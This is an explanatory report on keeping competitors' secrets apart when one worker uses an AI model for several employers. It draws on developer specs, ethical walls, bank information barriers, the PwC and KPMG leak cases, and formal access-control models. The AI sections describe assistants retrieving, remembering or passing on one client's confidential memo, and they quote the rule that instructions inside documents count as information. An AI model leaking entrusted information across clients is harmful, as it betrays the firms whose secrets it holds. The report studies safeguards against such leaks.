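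Dana still links the two assistants, because she can read Birch's memo on one screen and type a summary on the other. Separate assistants also can't detect that her Tuesday meetings clash unless they share the times she is busy, though her personal assistant could keep her calendar and show when she is free. Smaller clients may have no assistant to offer. If Birch's assistant is poor, Dana will be tempted to go back to her own without telling anyone, which would leave Birch worse off than an open arrangement with rules. Even so, for two direct competitors this option has the best legal support of the three, because it is the only one in which Birch has a contract with whoever holds its secrets.

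### What the developers' rules provide

The companies that build assistants have published their own answers about whom a model should serve. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

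*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the five levels of authority that principles in the Spec can have. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root principle, and only OpenAI can change a System principle. Developers can change Developer principles, and users can change User principles. A Guideline stops applying when the context makes clear that it should. An employer has no level of its own, so its authority depends on its role. If Birch supplies the assistant and writes its instructions as the developer, "never use these files for outside work" takes priority over anything Dana types. If Dana uses a personal account, Birch is only a third party.

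The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds rules on remembered information. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the instruction that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and reports that the Spec calls for Nissenbaum's principle of "contextual integrity". Information that suits a private answer may be out of place in an email or a shared document. In the Spec's example, a user who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks for help with a message to colleagues, which Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes as a request to change restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy.

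That is a sound rule, but the secret in the example belongs to the user, who would object if it got out. The price cut is Birch's secret, and Dana might be pleased to see it used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance in hard cases. An example with two rival employers would have given more guidance.

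The rule on side effects fits Birch's situation more closely. A model needs explicit and specific permission before it affects other people more harshly than social norms allow. In October, though, OpenAI moved this principle from Root to User level, where the user can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference. By itself, the rule might let Dana approve a side effect that falls entirely on Birch, but other parts of the Spec limit her. According to Mowshowitz, the Root level now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law. A request to undercut Birch with its own secret plan would probably be such a violation. An accidental leak is harder to classify that way because nobody has asked for anything unlawful. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI concedes its deployed models don't yet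 fully reflect the Spec.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It contains some absolute prohibitions but mostly sets out factors for Claude to weigh. Like agency law, it uses the term "principals", which The Decoder describes as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Here too, Birch is a principal only if it is the operator. The constitution tells Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information, not orders. Claude is therefore not bound by a line reading "for Birch staff only", but the line is evidence of how Birch expects people to handle the memo. The constitution also tells Claude to handle entrusted information responsibly and not to harm third parties on a principal's behalf. Those standards favour Birch, but Claude must still work out that the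 memo doesn't belong in Alder's pricing plan.

### Who can agree to a transfer?

Dana can't waive Birch's confidentiality, so someone at Birch with authority over the information has to agree before it is shared. The agreement should specify what may be shared, with whom and for what purpose. This is an approved release, meaning a deliberate and authorised removal of a restriction. For example, a finance director might approve the release of an old forecasting template.

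Even Birch's chief executive could not safely release the price cut to Alder. Competitors who exchange their future prices can break competition law in the United States and the European Union, whatever they have agreed, so Alder's lawyers should want to keep the memo out of Alder's files almost as much as Birch's do. The law does give Dana a way to report the safety defect without Birch's consent. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, and the EU directive has an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Neither rule was written to cover an assistant that sends test results to a competitor.

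The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's data, so it covers Cedar's files on individual borrowers but not Birch's pricing decision. Cedar is the controller of those files, the party that decides why and how to process them. A provider that handles them only on Cedar's instructions is a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract between the two. When Dana pastes a borrower's file into her own account, no such contract exists. She may become a controller, since she chose the tool and the purpose, and so may the provider if it trains on the conversation. The exemption for purely personal activities doesn't apply to a bank's lending. If the file then reaches strangers at Alder, Cedar generally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the borrower at risk. Cedar won't know about the breach until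 Dana or somebody at Alder reports it.

### When Dana leaves Birch

Dana's duty not to help Birch's competitors ends with the job, but her duty of confidence generally doesn't. Employers have to accept that departing staff remember things, but they do require them to return or delete documents. An assistant's persistent memory is much more like a document than a recollection. Once Dana has left, she has no good reason to keep a stored sentence about Birch's prices.

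After Birch's mailbox is disconnected, copies of its contents may remain in old conversations, uploaded files, search indexes and pages that Dana shared with colleagues. Notes that the assistant wrote during Alder's work may also be based on something it read at Birch without naming the company, so a search for "Birch" will miss them. Dana can keep her writing preferences, her own pay records and the general method behind her forecasts, but the regional weights must be deleted.

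She should talk to Birch before she deletes anything. If a dispute is likely, the law may require her to preserve evidence, and a hurried clean-up can look like concealment. It's better to agree with Birch on what to return, hand it over, delete the remaining copies and keep a record of the deletion that doesn't repeat the secrets. When a provider processes personal data on an employer's behalf, the GDPR requires the provider to delete or return the data at the end of the service, whichever the employer chooses.

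Asking the assistant whether it has forgotten Birch proves very little. Cornelißen notes that under the Model Spec, a model must not claim that something is stored, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this. Dana should instead check the account's memory settings, the provider's deletion terms, and whether the account allowed training on her conversations. If it did, the provider may already have used Birch's memo to train a newer model, and clearing the assistant's memory will not remove the memo from that model.

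## How do law firms, banks and consultancies keep clients' secrets apart?

A lawyer who changes firms can still remember her old client's secrets after returning every document. Law firms therefore set up an ethical wall, or screen, which keeps named people away from a client's matter. This is a type of information barrier, an arrangement that stops information passing between parts of an organisation or between clients. Banks and consultancies have their own versions. Because people can't be made to forget what they know, the rules control who works on what and who talks to whom.

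### One lawyer's conflict becomes the firm's

Nearly every US state has adopted the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, with changes of its own. Under Rule 1.7, which covers current clients, a lawyer may not act for one client directly against another unless she reasonably believes she can serve both properly and each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. The same conditions apply to work that her duties to someone else could seriously limit. Even with consent, she can't bring one client's claim against another in the same lawsuit (Spahn 2022, *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*).

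Competition between clients is usually not a conflict of interest by itself. Under an official comment to the rule, a lawyer can ordinarily represent competing businesses in unrelated litigation without either's consent. She could represent Alder in a dispute with its landlord and Birch in a dispute with its shipping company at the same time, but advising both on their spring prices would be much harder to defend.

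Rule 1.9 protects former clients. A lawyer who once represented Birch may not represent Alder against Birch in the same or a substantially related matter unless Birch consents in writing. She also may not use Birch's confidential information to Birch's disadvantage unless that information has become generally known.

Suppose that this lawyer defended Birch in a patent dispute with Alder and then joins the firm that represents Alder. She can't work on the case, and neither can her new colleagues, because Rule 1.10 imputes her conflict to all of them. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* reproduces an official comment that treats a firm as essentially one lawyer. In agency law, imputation runs from an agent to a principal, but here it runs between colleagues. The rule is harsh on these colleagues, most of whom have never heard of Birch, but Birch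 can't check what they tell one another.

### What a valid screen needs

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023) allows the firm to keep Alder as a client, without Birch's consent, if the newcomer's conflict comes from her previous firm and the new firm screens her properly. The ABA added this exception in 2009. Before then, its rules allowed screens only in special cases, such as when a lawyer left government service.

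Rule 1.0(k), which Reed Smith's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2024) reprints with the official comments, defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter. The firm must do this in time, with procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. The comments explain that "in time" means as soon as practical after the firm knows, or should know, that it needs a screen. If the newcomer has already spent a week with Alder's team, a screen does little good because it can't undo what she has told them.

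The newcomer should acknowledge that she may not discuss the case with colleagues, and the people working on it should know that they may not discuss it with her. Depending on the circumstances, the firm may also ask her to promise in writing to comply, block her access to the paper and electronic files, and remind everyone periodically. She may not receive any of the fee from the case, although an official comment allows her to keep a salary or partnership share that was set independently beforehand.

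Birch gets prompt written notice, with a description of the screen and a statement that a court may be able to review it. The firm must agree to answer Birch's questions and objections promptly. If Birch asks in writing, the newcomer and a partner must certify at reasonable intervals that they have complied, and they must do so again when the screen ends.

States differ on when they allow screening. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* summarises an opinion that allows it only when a lawyer joins a firm, so existing colleagues can't be screened from each other's conflicts. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* go further. If the newcomer has material information about the case, they allow a screen only if neither her involvement nor her information would give the new client a substantial benefit.

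### Lists and crossings at a bank

Banks often have to keep secrets from their own traders. Suppose Cedar's advisers are secretly helping a buyer prepare a bid for a listed bicycle maker, and Cedar also has a US broker-dealer, a business that trades securities for itself and its customers. Anyone who bought the bicycle maker's shares before the bid was announced could expect an easy profit.

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires every registered broker-dealer to establish, maintain and enforce written policies to prevent the misuse of material non-public information, meaning facts the public doesn't have and an investor would consider important. The policies must be "reasonably designed" for the firm's own business, so the Act doesn't prescribe a standard information barrier. A firm can break this rule even if nobody trades on a secret, because failing to enforce the policy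 is itself a violation.

Firms usually put advisers and lenders on the private side of a wall, and traders, salespeople and research analysts on the public side. A small compliance team, often called the control room, can see both sides. When the advisers start work on the bid, the control room adds the bicycle maker to a watch list that few other people can read. Trading continues while the control room looks for trades that suggest a leak.

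Later, often when the deal becomes public, the bank moves the company to a restricted list that its traders can see. It then stops or limits its own trading in the shares and its research on them. The bank waits until then because a trader who sees that the bicycle maker is newly restricted can guess that something is going on. An assistant would give away a similar hint if it told Dana's colleagues at Alder that it couldn't discuss spring prices because of another client.

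Sometimes the advisers need help from someone on the public side, such as an analyst who knows the bicycle market. Bringing that person "over the wall" typically takes several steps:

1. The advisers ask the control room for permission and explain why they need this particular analyst.
2. The control room checks the request, often with the analyst's supervisor, and tells the analyst what restrictions will apply.
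3. It records the analyst's name, the time and the reason, and only then do the advisers share the information.
4. The analyst may not publish on the company or discuss it with traders until the information is public or too old to matter.

Banks do something similar with outside investors before a large share sale. Without naming the company, the banker first asks whether the investor is willing to receive inside information and stop trading in the company's shares. The banker names the company only if the investor agrees.

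That order of events avoids a problem that lawyers often can't solve. According to a comment to Rule 1.7, informed consent may be impossible when one client won't let the lawyer tell another the relevant facts. Dana has the same problem at Alder, because explaining exactly why she shouldn't write its pricing plan would reveal that Birch is about to change its prices.

### PwC and the tax briefings

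Consultancies rely mainly on contracts and separate client teams. A consultancy that advises two battery makers might give each its own staff and folders, and promise that nobody will move from one team to the other for some months. The industry has no general equivalent of Rule 1.10, although tax advisers and auditors have professional codes.

PwC Australia had neither separate teams nor a cooling-off period for Peter Collins, its head of international tax. According to the Australian Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), Collins signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury in December 2013 so he could advise it on new laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. He shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and overseas, and some of them passed it to clients or potential clients. PwC then helped companies sidestep a law that took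 effect in January 2016. It earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of this work, which put A$180 million a year in tax at risk.

The leak came out slowly, and nobody at PwC reported it. By April 2016 the tax office had noticed companies working around the new law, and it demanded documents from the four big accounting firms. PwC withheld many of its documents by claiming legal privilege. The tax office eventually got some internal emails, and at the end of 2017 it found hints of a breach. It shared selected documents with the federal police, but after about a year both agencies concluded there wasn't enough evidence for a formal investigation. The case didn't reach the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents, until July 2020.

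The Board ended Collins's registration, barred him from reapplying for two years, and found that PwC had inadequate arrangements for managing conflicts of interest. The sanctions became public in January 2023, and 144 pages of redacted emails followed in May. PwC's chief executive stood down within a week. In July, PwC named and let go eight partners, including the chief executive, according to AAP's *The world 'deserves the truth' behind PwC scandal*.

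The commercial damage far exceeded the A$2.5 million. The Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025) reports that PwC had 188 federal contracts worth about A$507 million when the Board announced its findings. PwC sold its government consulting business in November 2023 and later agreed not to bid for new federal work, a pause that lasted from April 2024 to July 2025. By June 2025 it had three active contracts worth about A$12 million with the agencies covered by federal procurement rules. Police and Board inquiries into former partners were still open then.

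The case shows that a promise achieves little without separation. Collins signed three confidentiality agreements while also leading the practice that could profit from breaking them. PwC told the Senate committee that 63 people had received at least one email containing the confidential material, and argued that the email didn't show on its face that anyone was breaking a confidence. That argument is self-serving, but the danger is real, because honest colleagues can pass on a secret once it is no longer labelled with its source.

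### How well do walls work?

KPMG Australia had a barrier, but it failed. In June 2026 its chairman told a parliamentary hearing that unredacted information about the telecoms company Optus had moved "through an ethical divider" to a team bidding to audit its rival Telstra. Earlier internal and external investigations had found a whistleblower's allegations unsubstantiated, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). The whistleblower also alleged that KPMG had used board papers from Lendlease, a property company it audited, to win other audits. Lendlease heard about this a year after the first internal complaint.

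KPMG, the firm suspected of the leak, ran the investigation and decided when to tell the client, which could hardly object to a leak it didn't know about. Legal documents show that KPMG had been advised that it need not do more about the allegations (Tse, *KPMG legally advised that 'no further action was needed'*, 2026). Its chief executive and head of audit later resigned over an investigation that lacked "necessary rigour" (Tjaardstra, *KPMG Australia's CEO and audit head resign after failed whistleblower investigation*, 2026). In July the firm stopped taking new state government work and dismissed a partner (Accounting Today, *KPMG stops new Australia state government work, sacks partner*, 2026).

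Outside supervision helps, but a firm can still neglect a barrier that the law requires. In January 2024 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges over leaks about planned sales of large blocks of shares. The Commission found, among other things, that the bank had not enforced the barrier between the desk arranging the sales and a trading division on the public side.

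Scandals don't show how often walls fail, because undetected leaks are never counted. Financial economists have looked for signs of leaks in trading records, with mixed results. Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman (2008), in *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates*, studied mutual funds that belonged to the same groups as lending banks. The funds' trades in the borrowers' shares suggested that they had received information from the banks. John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, studied trading through individual brokers and found little sign that investment banks' clients profited from inside information about the banks' deals. Both studies infer leaks from trades, so they would miss a leak that affected a bid or a negotiation instead.

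Courts have seen the same weakness in law firms' screens. In *Ullman v. Denco*, a 2015 case about a paralegal who had changed firms, the court held that a screen would not be effective even though its measures matched or exceeded those other courts had approved. This account comes from bernabepr, a legal ethics blog whose author dislikes screening. The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of effective ethical screens* (2023) lists monitoring and internal penalties among the measures that may make a screen effective. The firm does its own monitoring and imposes its own penalties, and the certificates Birch receives come from the people Birch has reason to doubt. The certificates still have some value, because a lawyer who signs a false one risks her career.

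### One person on both sides

A wall separates two groups of people, and Dana belongs to both. If she were a lawyer, a screen could protect Alder's case only by taking her off it. To stay on the case, she would need valid consent from Birch, which has no reason to give it because she knows about its price cut and would be planning a rival's prices. Dana may be able to withdraw just by asking a colleague at Alder to write the pricing plan.

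Her assistant could instead run as two copies, one connected to Alder's tenant and the other to Birch's, each with its own context window and persistent memory. The copies would use the same underlying model but would be more separate than two partners at a law firm, who share profits and meet in the corridor. If the copies shared a memory, they would be "essentially one lawyer" again.

Developers can also clear what a copy has read, which is roughly what happens when a lawyer leaves a firm. Under Rule 1.10(b), the firm may then generally take on work against the clients she took with her, unless the matter is the same or substantially related and someone who remains has material confidential information about it. A new session with no access to Birch's memo, or to any notes based on it, is in much the same position as a firm after the only lawyer who knew the confidential information has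 left.

This leaves more time to correct a mistake. If the assistant has read Birch's memo while drafting Alder's plan, Dana can throw away the draft and start again in a clean session, whereas a law firm can't make a lawyer forget a document. But restarting works only if someone notices the mistake before Alder receives the draft, and Dana will still remember what she has read on her own screen.

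File restrictions, records of who saw what, and notice to the affected client all carry over to software almost unchanged. The procedure for crossing a wall may work better with software. An analyst who learns of a bid can be kept off normal work for months, whereas a copy of the assistant could examine one approved document, return an approved answer and then shut down.

Rules that rely on a person's motives work poorly on an AI assistant, which earns no fee that a firm could withhold and isn't deterred by the threat of dismissal. Dana is the one who is tempted, since Alder may reward her for an unusually good plan. An instruction not to use Birch's memo resembles a screened lawyer's written undertaking, but the assistant has no career to lose by breaking it, so keeping the memo secret has to depend more on blocking access. Dana's employers also have no control room. Cedar's compliance team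 can watch both sides of Cedar's wall, but neither Alder nor Birch would let the other inspect its files.

### Walls for AI agents

The ABA's ethics committee addressed some of this in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The committee was especially concerned about "self-learning" tools, which use what lawyers type to improve later answers. Such a tool can reveal one client's information to lawyers working for another client, even if only one firm uses the tool, and those lawyers may pass the information on without recognising where it came from. The opinion therefore requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into a self-learning tool. A general sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what the risks are and how others might use the information against the client.

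A provider's promise not to train on Dana's conversations would address much of the concern about self-learning raised in the opinion, but her assistant could still retrieve Birch's memo or store a sentence from it.

Vendors have made the most detailed arguments about agents. In *Long Horizon Agents and Ethical Walls* (2026), Gabe Pereyra, a founder of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, argues that long-running agents break existing controls in three ways. He says firms built those controls around a person opening a document, but an agent chooses what to read and may open hundreds of files in minutes. It also keeps what it has read, so facts from one matter can affect its work on another. And it works too fast for a supervising lawyer to check each step.

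Pereyra proposes confining each agent to a single matter and applying the firm's existing walls to what it retrieves, remembers and produces. If the software can't confirm that a document belongs to the matter, the agent should skip it and flag the uncertainty. He says traditional document systems often grant access in such cases and record it for later review. He also says the firm should keep logs detailed enough to show a court what the agent read. Pereyra has a product to sell, but his diagnosis fits the older rules, since a screen that blocks a lawyer's access to a file is pointless if her agent can still open it.

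Bana and Mandou-Berranger, of the International Bar Association's policy unit, have less to gain from the argument and support part of it in *AI, lawyers and law firms*. They warn that even a firm's own AI system can expose client information to colleagues who don't know where it came from and so fail to protect it. They add that individual lawyers can't supervise an agent that has taken over work from the office staff, so the firm has to oversee the whole system. They don't assess any particular product.

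On 23 July 2026 Harvey made its connection to wall software from Intapp, another vendor, available to all customers. Intapp supplies walls to more than 70% of the hundred largest US law firms, according to Harvey (2026). Harvey's software now copies the restrictions a firm has set in Intapp, updates them when they change, and blocks access when it can't confirm that a user is allowed in. Both companies' systems keep logs. Firms need an Intapp cloud licence and a separate connector licence. Harvey claims that the walls hold across its product, but the announcement contains no test results.

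Regulators may soon expect something of this kind. Intapp's *What does AI governance have to do with your ethical wall programs?* quotes guidance from a California State Bar committee that poorly configured agents "may unintentionally disclose confidential information across different matters". In March 2026 the same committee approved a proposal to add AI to the internal policies that a firm's managers must maintain. The change, in which Intapp has an obvious interest, would amend an official comment, not the rule itself, and needs the California Supreme Court's approval.

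Even if Harvey's integration works as described, it wouldn't by itself solve Dana's problem. According to the July announcement, lawyers see only the resources they have permission to access. That is enough when nobody should have access to both sides of a wall, but Dana has permission for both. Pereyra's proposal to confine each agent to one matter would come much closer to what she needs if Alder and Birch were treated as separate matters. A law firm can impose that rule on all its matters, but no single organisation runs the systems of both Alder and Birch.

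## Can the separation be written as a rule that software enforces?

Software that confines an assistant to one client at a time has to decide, for every file, whether the assistant may open it and whether it may write to it. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) presents a small mathematical model for such decisions, based on the practice of British financial firms. ("Chinese wall" is an older name for an ethical wall.) The model's typical user is a market analyst, who may advise companies in different industries but not two that compete.

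### The Brewer-Nash model

The model sorts information into three levels. Objects, the lowest level, are files about a single company. All the objects about one company make up its company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies make up a conflict class. Alder and Birch form one conflict class. Cedar is in another by itself, since Dana works for no other bank. The software also keeps a table of which subject has opened which object. A subject is whoever or whatever asks for access, for now Dana.

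The read rule compares each request with this table:

read(s, o) is allowed if, for every object p that s has already read: dataset(p) = dataset(o) or class(p) ≠ class(o)

On her first day Dana has read nothing, so she may open any company's files. Once she opens Alder's sales figures, she can no longer read Birch's files, because they are in the same class but a different dataset. She can still read Cedar's. If she had started with Birch, she would have lost access to Alder's files instead. Brewer and Nash prove that no subject can ever read more than one dataset in a class. A firm therefore needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, so a firm with two battery makers in one class needs at least two analysts.

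Bell-LaPadula, the main military model of the time, instead gave each document a classification and each person a clearance, and compared the two. Suppose Birch's usual analyst falls ill and a manager wants Dana to fill in. That is safe only if she has never opened an Alder file. Her clearance doesn't record that, so the software has to keep a history of the files she has opened.

The write rule is stricter:

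write(s, o) is allowed if the read rule lets s open o, and s has read no unsanitised object p with dataset(p) ≠ dataset(o)

Sanitised data, such as an average price for a whole industry, is company information disguised so that readers can't tell whose it is. It has its own dataset and class, and everyone may read it.

While Dana has read only Alder's files, she may write to them. After she also reads a Cedar loan file, she can still read both companies' files but may not write to either. The loan file blocks her from writing to Alder's files, and Alder's sales figures block her from writing to Cedar's.

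This harsh rule stops information from leaking through a second worker. Tom works for Birch and Cedar, so he and Dana both comply with the read rule. Suppose Tom's assistant mentions Birch's price cut in a Cedar file about loans to battery makers. Dana opens that file in her work for the bank and learns about the price cut without ever opening a Birch file. The write rule prevents the first step. Because Tom has read Birch's files, nothing acting for him may write to Cedar's.

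To move information between two files, a subject must read one and write to the other. The write rule permits this only if both files belong to the same company or the file being read is sanitised. Moving information through several files repeats this step, so unsanitised information never leaves its own company's dataset.

Sanitised data is the weak point. Brewer and Nash assume that the disguise works and don't examine how readers might undo it. With only two battery makers, it wouldn't work, since anyone who knows Alder's price and the average of the two prices can calculate Birch's. The write rule also gives no way to create sanitised data, because a person who has read Alder's files can't write to the sanitised dataset either. Someone has to create it outside the rule, through an approved release.

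### Criticisms and repairs

Conflict classes work only if rivalry divides companies into separate groups, an assumption Lin (1989) objected to the same year in *Chinese wall security policy*. Suppose Birch also makes chargers and competes with Fir, which makes chargers but no batteries. Alder competes with Birch, and Birch with Fir, but Alder and Fir don't compete, so the conflict isn't transitive. A class containing all three would needlessly stop Dana from working for both Alder and Fir. If Fir had its own class, someone who knew Birch's charger plans could work for its competitor Fir.

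The remedy is to list conflicting pairs instead of classes. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) reports that most researchers now accept Lin's point. It adds that Brewer and Nash probably knew that conflicts are more general than classes allow, but used classes to make their model easy to compare with Bell-LaPadula. Pairs would also suit Dana's employers, since Birch can name its rivals without knowing who else she works for.

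Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, criticized the write rule because it prevents a consultant with two clients from entering anything into the system, and even a consultant with one client from posting a public notice. Sandhu blamed this on treating the consultant and the programs running for her as a single subject. Software can stop a program from copying a secret without the consultant's knowledge, but it can't stop a dishonest consultant from leaking the secret by telephone. Sandhu was concerned about Trojan horses, programs with a hidden malicious function. An assistant that retrieves the wrong memo isn't malicious, but it also acts with Dana's permissions and without her knowledge.

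Sandhu therefore applied the write rule to programs rather than people. Dana could log in for Alder, and every program she started in that session could read and write only Alder's files. To write to Cedar's files, she would have to log out and start a session limited to Cedar's.

In *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies*, Bolshakov and Reshetova (2007) showed how to set this up in the FreeBSD operating system. Their example user, Mary, gets a login called "Mary.Banks.A" when she starts work for a bank, and "Mary.Banks.A.Oil.B" when she adds an oil company. From the second login she can read public documents, but to edit one she has to log out and log back in as "Mary". The administrator must create every possible kind of login in advance, which means (C + 1)^N of them for N industries of C companies each. Two industries of two companies need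 nine, but ten industries of five companies would need about 60 million.

*On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) loosens the write rule and lets the conflicts change as information moves. Tom could write in Cedar's file after reading Birch's, but Cedar would then be in conflict with Alder, as Birch is, so nobody who had read Alder's files could then open Cedar's. Tom could work more freely, but Dana might lose access to her files at the bank without knowing why.

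Capozucca and colleagues instead examined what happens to a permission that someone already has. If Dana is editing Alder's plan and opens a Cedar file, she loses the right to save the plan. The original model revokes her write permission only implicitly, so she may not find out until the save fails. Brewer and Nash also didn't make clear whether permission to write includes permission to read, and Capozucca and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which Brewer and Nash had meant. They wrote precise rules for both interpretations and added a second table that records who may currently write where. Software can use that table to warn Dana before she opens the Cedar file, so she can decide whether to go ahead.

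They then checked the model with {log}, a program that solves problems in set theory, and Coq, a program that verifies proofs. All four original theorems held after they tightened the definitions. A weaker version, in which reading a new file left old write permissions in place, broke the write rule. An assistant could easily have this flaw. It might get permission to edit Alder's plan in the morning, read a Cedar loan file at noon, and use the same permission to save the plan in the afternoon.

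The proof about information flow covers movement from file to file. Capozucca and colleagues leave it to later work to prove that information from two competitors can't reach the same person indirectly.

### Who or what is the subject?

Whether one assistant can serve Dana under these rules depends on what the software counts as the subject. Brewer and Nash define the subject as a human being. They warn against counting each combination of person and program separately, because a person could then open two competitors' files by using two programs. Under their definition, no assistant could serve Dana at both Alder and Birch, since she couldn't have both jobs. Sandhu's version has the same effect because, although it gives her separate sessions, it also keeps a record of everything she has read, which may never include two companies from one class.

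Both models suit a firm that can give the second client to another analyst. But Dana works for both Alder and Birch, and if they have each given informed consent to her two jobs, a rule that locks her out of Birch's files overrides that agreement.

The software could apply the rule to accounts instead, but the result depends on whose accounts they are. Dana has a login at each employer, and each tenant records only what happens inside it. Neither Alder's software nor Birch's has a record of her reading the other's files, so neither ever blocks her. Her account with the assistant's provider, however, covers everything she does, so reading her first Alder file would permanently block her from Birch's files.

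Counting the language model itself would be unworkable, because the same model may answer requests from millions of people, and once anyone at Alder used it, no one at Birch could. It would also be pointless, because the model keeps nothing from the requests it answers.

The most sensible subject for the rule is the session, meaning one context window and everything that has entered it, because information read in a session can affect what is written there. A session that has read Alder's files may write to Alder but may not open Birch's files. A new session starts with a clean record. If a session has never received anything from Birch, it can't disclose Birch's memo or let the memo influence its advice. An instruction to keep quiet about the memo can't guarantee that the memo won't influence the advice.

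But the new session has to be empty, so every stored memory and every summary passed between agents should count as an object in the dataset of the company whose session produced it.

Brewer and Nash's warning still applies, because Dana can now read both companies' files by opening two windows. That is acceptable only if both companies have agreed to let her know both sets of secrets. The software restricts only the assistant, so her contracts govern what she does with those secrets. Under this version of the rule, Dana can use one assistant product for all three employers only if it runs in separate sessions with separate memories.

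### Labels that only rise

Some legitimate work needs information from two organisations. Suppose Alder applies to Cedar for a loan and agrees that Dana may use its sales figures in the bank's assessment. A session that can read only one company's files couldn't combine the information for that assessment.

Sandhu's labels make it possible to write the separation as a rule that software enforces. Each label has one slot for every conflict class, so in Dana's case it has a slot for a battery maker and a slot for a bank. Birch's memo has the label [Birch, –], and a public market report has [–, –]. Information may go only to a place whose label includes every entry in the information's own label. When a document combines two sources, its label takes the entries of both. This combined label is the least upper bound of the two source labels, which means the lowest label that covers them both.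 A set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

A document that combines information from Alder and Birch would need both names in the same slot, so no ordinary label can cover it. Sandhu gives such a combination a special top label that no program receives, so no program can read the document.

| What the draft draws on | Its label | Where it may go |
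|---|---|---|
| A public market report | [–, –] | Anywhere |
| Alder's sales figures | [Alder, –] | Alder's files, or a folder labelled for Alder and Cedar together |
| Alder's sales figures and a Cedar loan file | [Alder, Cedar] | Only a folder labelled for both |
| Alder's sales figures and Birch's memo | Top label | Nowhere that anyone can read |

Combined data always gets the stricter label, which is safe but soon becomes a nuisance because software can't reliably tell which sources a model used for a particular paragraph. It has to label the draft according to everything the session has read, so the session's label can rise but never fall. This problem is known as label creep.

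For example, Dana starts a session with a public market report, and the assistant can still write anywhere. She asks when Thursday's call is, and the search returns an email from Cedar, which raises the session's label to [–, Cedar]. Reading Alder's sales figures then raises it to [Alder, Cedar]. The finished pricing plan contains nothing from Cedar, but the assistant can't save it in Alder's folder because the label still includes Cedar.

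Her calendar would cause even more trouble. It contains meetings at both Alder and Birch, so reading it in full would require the top label. The software would have to either block the calendar or let the session read it and then stop the session from sending anything to anyone.

Dana can start again in a new session, but she will have to repeat some work. Limiting each search to one employer's files keeps labels lower, but the assistant will miss the Cedar email she wanted. A filter could turn every calendar entry into "busy" before the session reads it. Each time, the filter would be making an approved release, so someone has to authorise the filter beforehand.

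### A rule based on who was present

A memory label can also list people instead of companies. In August 2026 Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposed this for assistants that take part in conversations with several people. Each remembered item F has an audience, Aud(F), made up of the people present when the assistant recorded it. Each new conversation C has a set of current viewers, V(C), which the software works out from the messaging service's records. The item may enter the context window only if:

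V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

Everyone present now must already belong to the item's audience. The software checks this before it sends anything to the model, so the result doesn't depend on the model's discretion.

Liu's central guarantee is one-way confinement, which means that an item never enters a conversation with anyone outside its audience. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose F enters C, and let p be any viewer in V(C). The rule admitted F, so V(C) ⊆ Aud(F).
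2. Therefore p ∈ Aud(F), and since p could be any viewer, nobody present is outside the audience.

Suppose Ben, who works at Birch, mentions the price cut in a chat with Dana and her assistant. The item's audience is {Dana, Ben}. The next day, Dana and the assistant discuss spring prices with Ana from Alder. The viewers are now {Dana, Ana}, and Ana isn't in the item's audience, so the assistant can't use the price cut. If Ben writes to Dana again, the assistant can use the price cut in that chat.

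If Ben brings along a colleague from Birch who helped plan the price cut, the software still leaves the item out, because she wasn't there when the assistant recorded it. Liu accepts such mistakes because otherwise the software would have to guess who else knows a secret. When the software can't establish who is present, it admits only public items. An attacker who plants a false memory can't widen its audience, because the audience depends on who was present when it was recorded, not on what the text says.

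Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, including attempts to pry and conversations with unclear participants. The software let all the permitted information into the context and no forbidden items. A comparison system without the rule let in forbidden items every time. Both results follow from the design, because a correct membership check can't admit forbidden items and Liu defined the comparison system to admit them. The test is evidence that the software follows the rule on synthetic data, but it doesn't show how well the rule would work with real conversations or mistaken identities.

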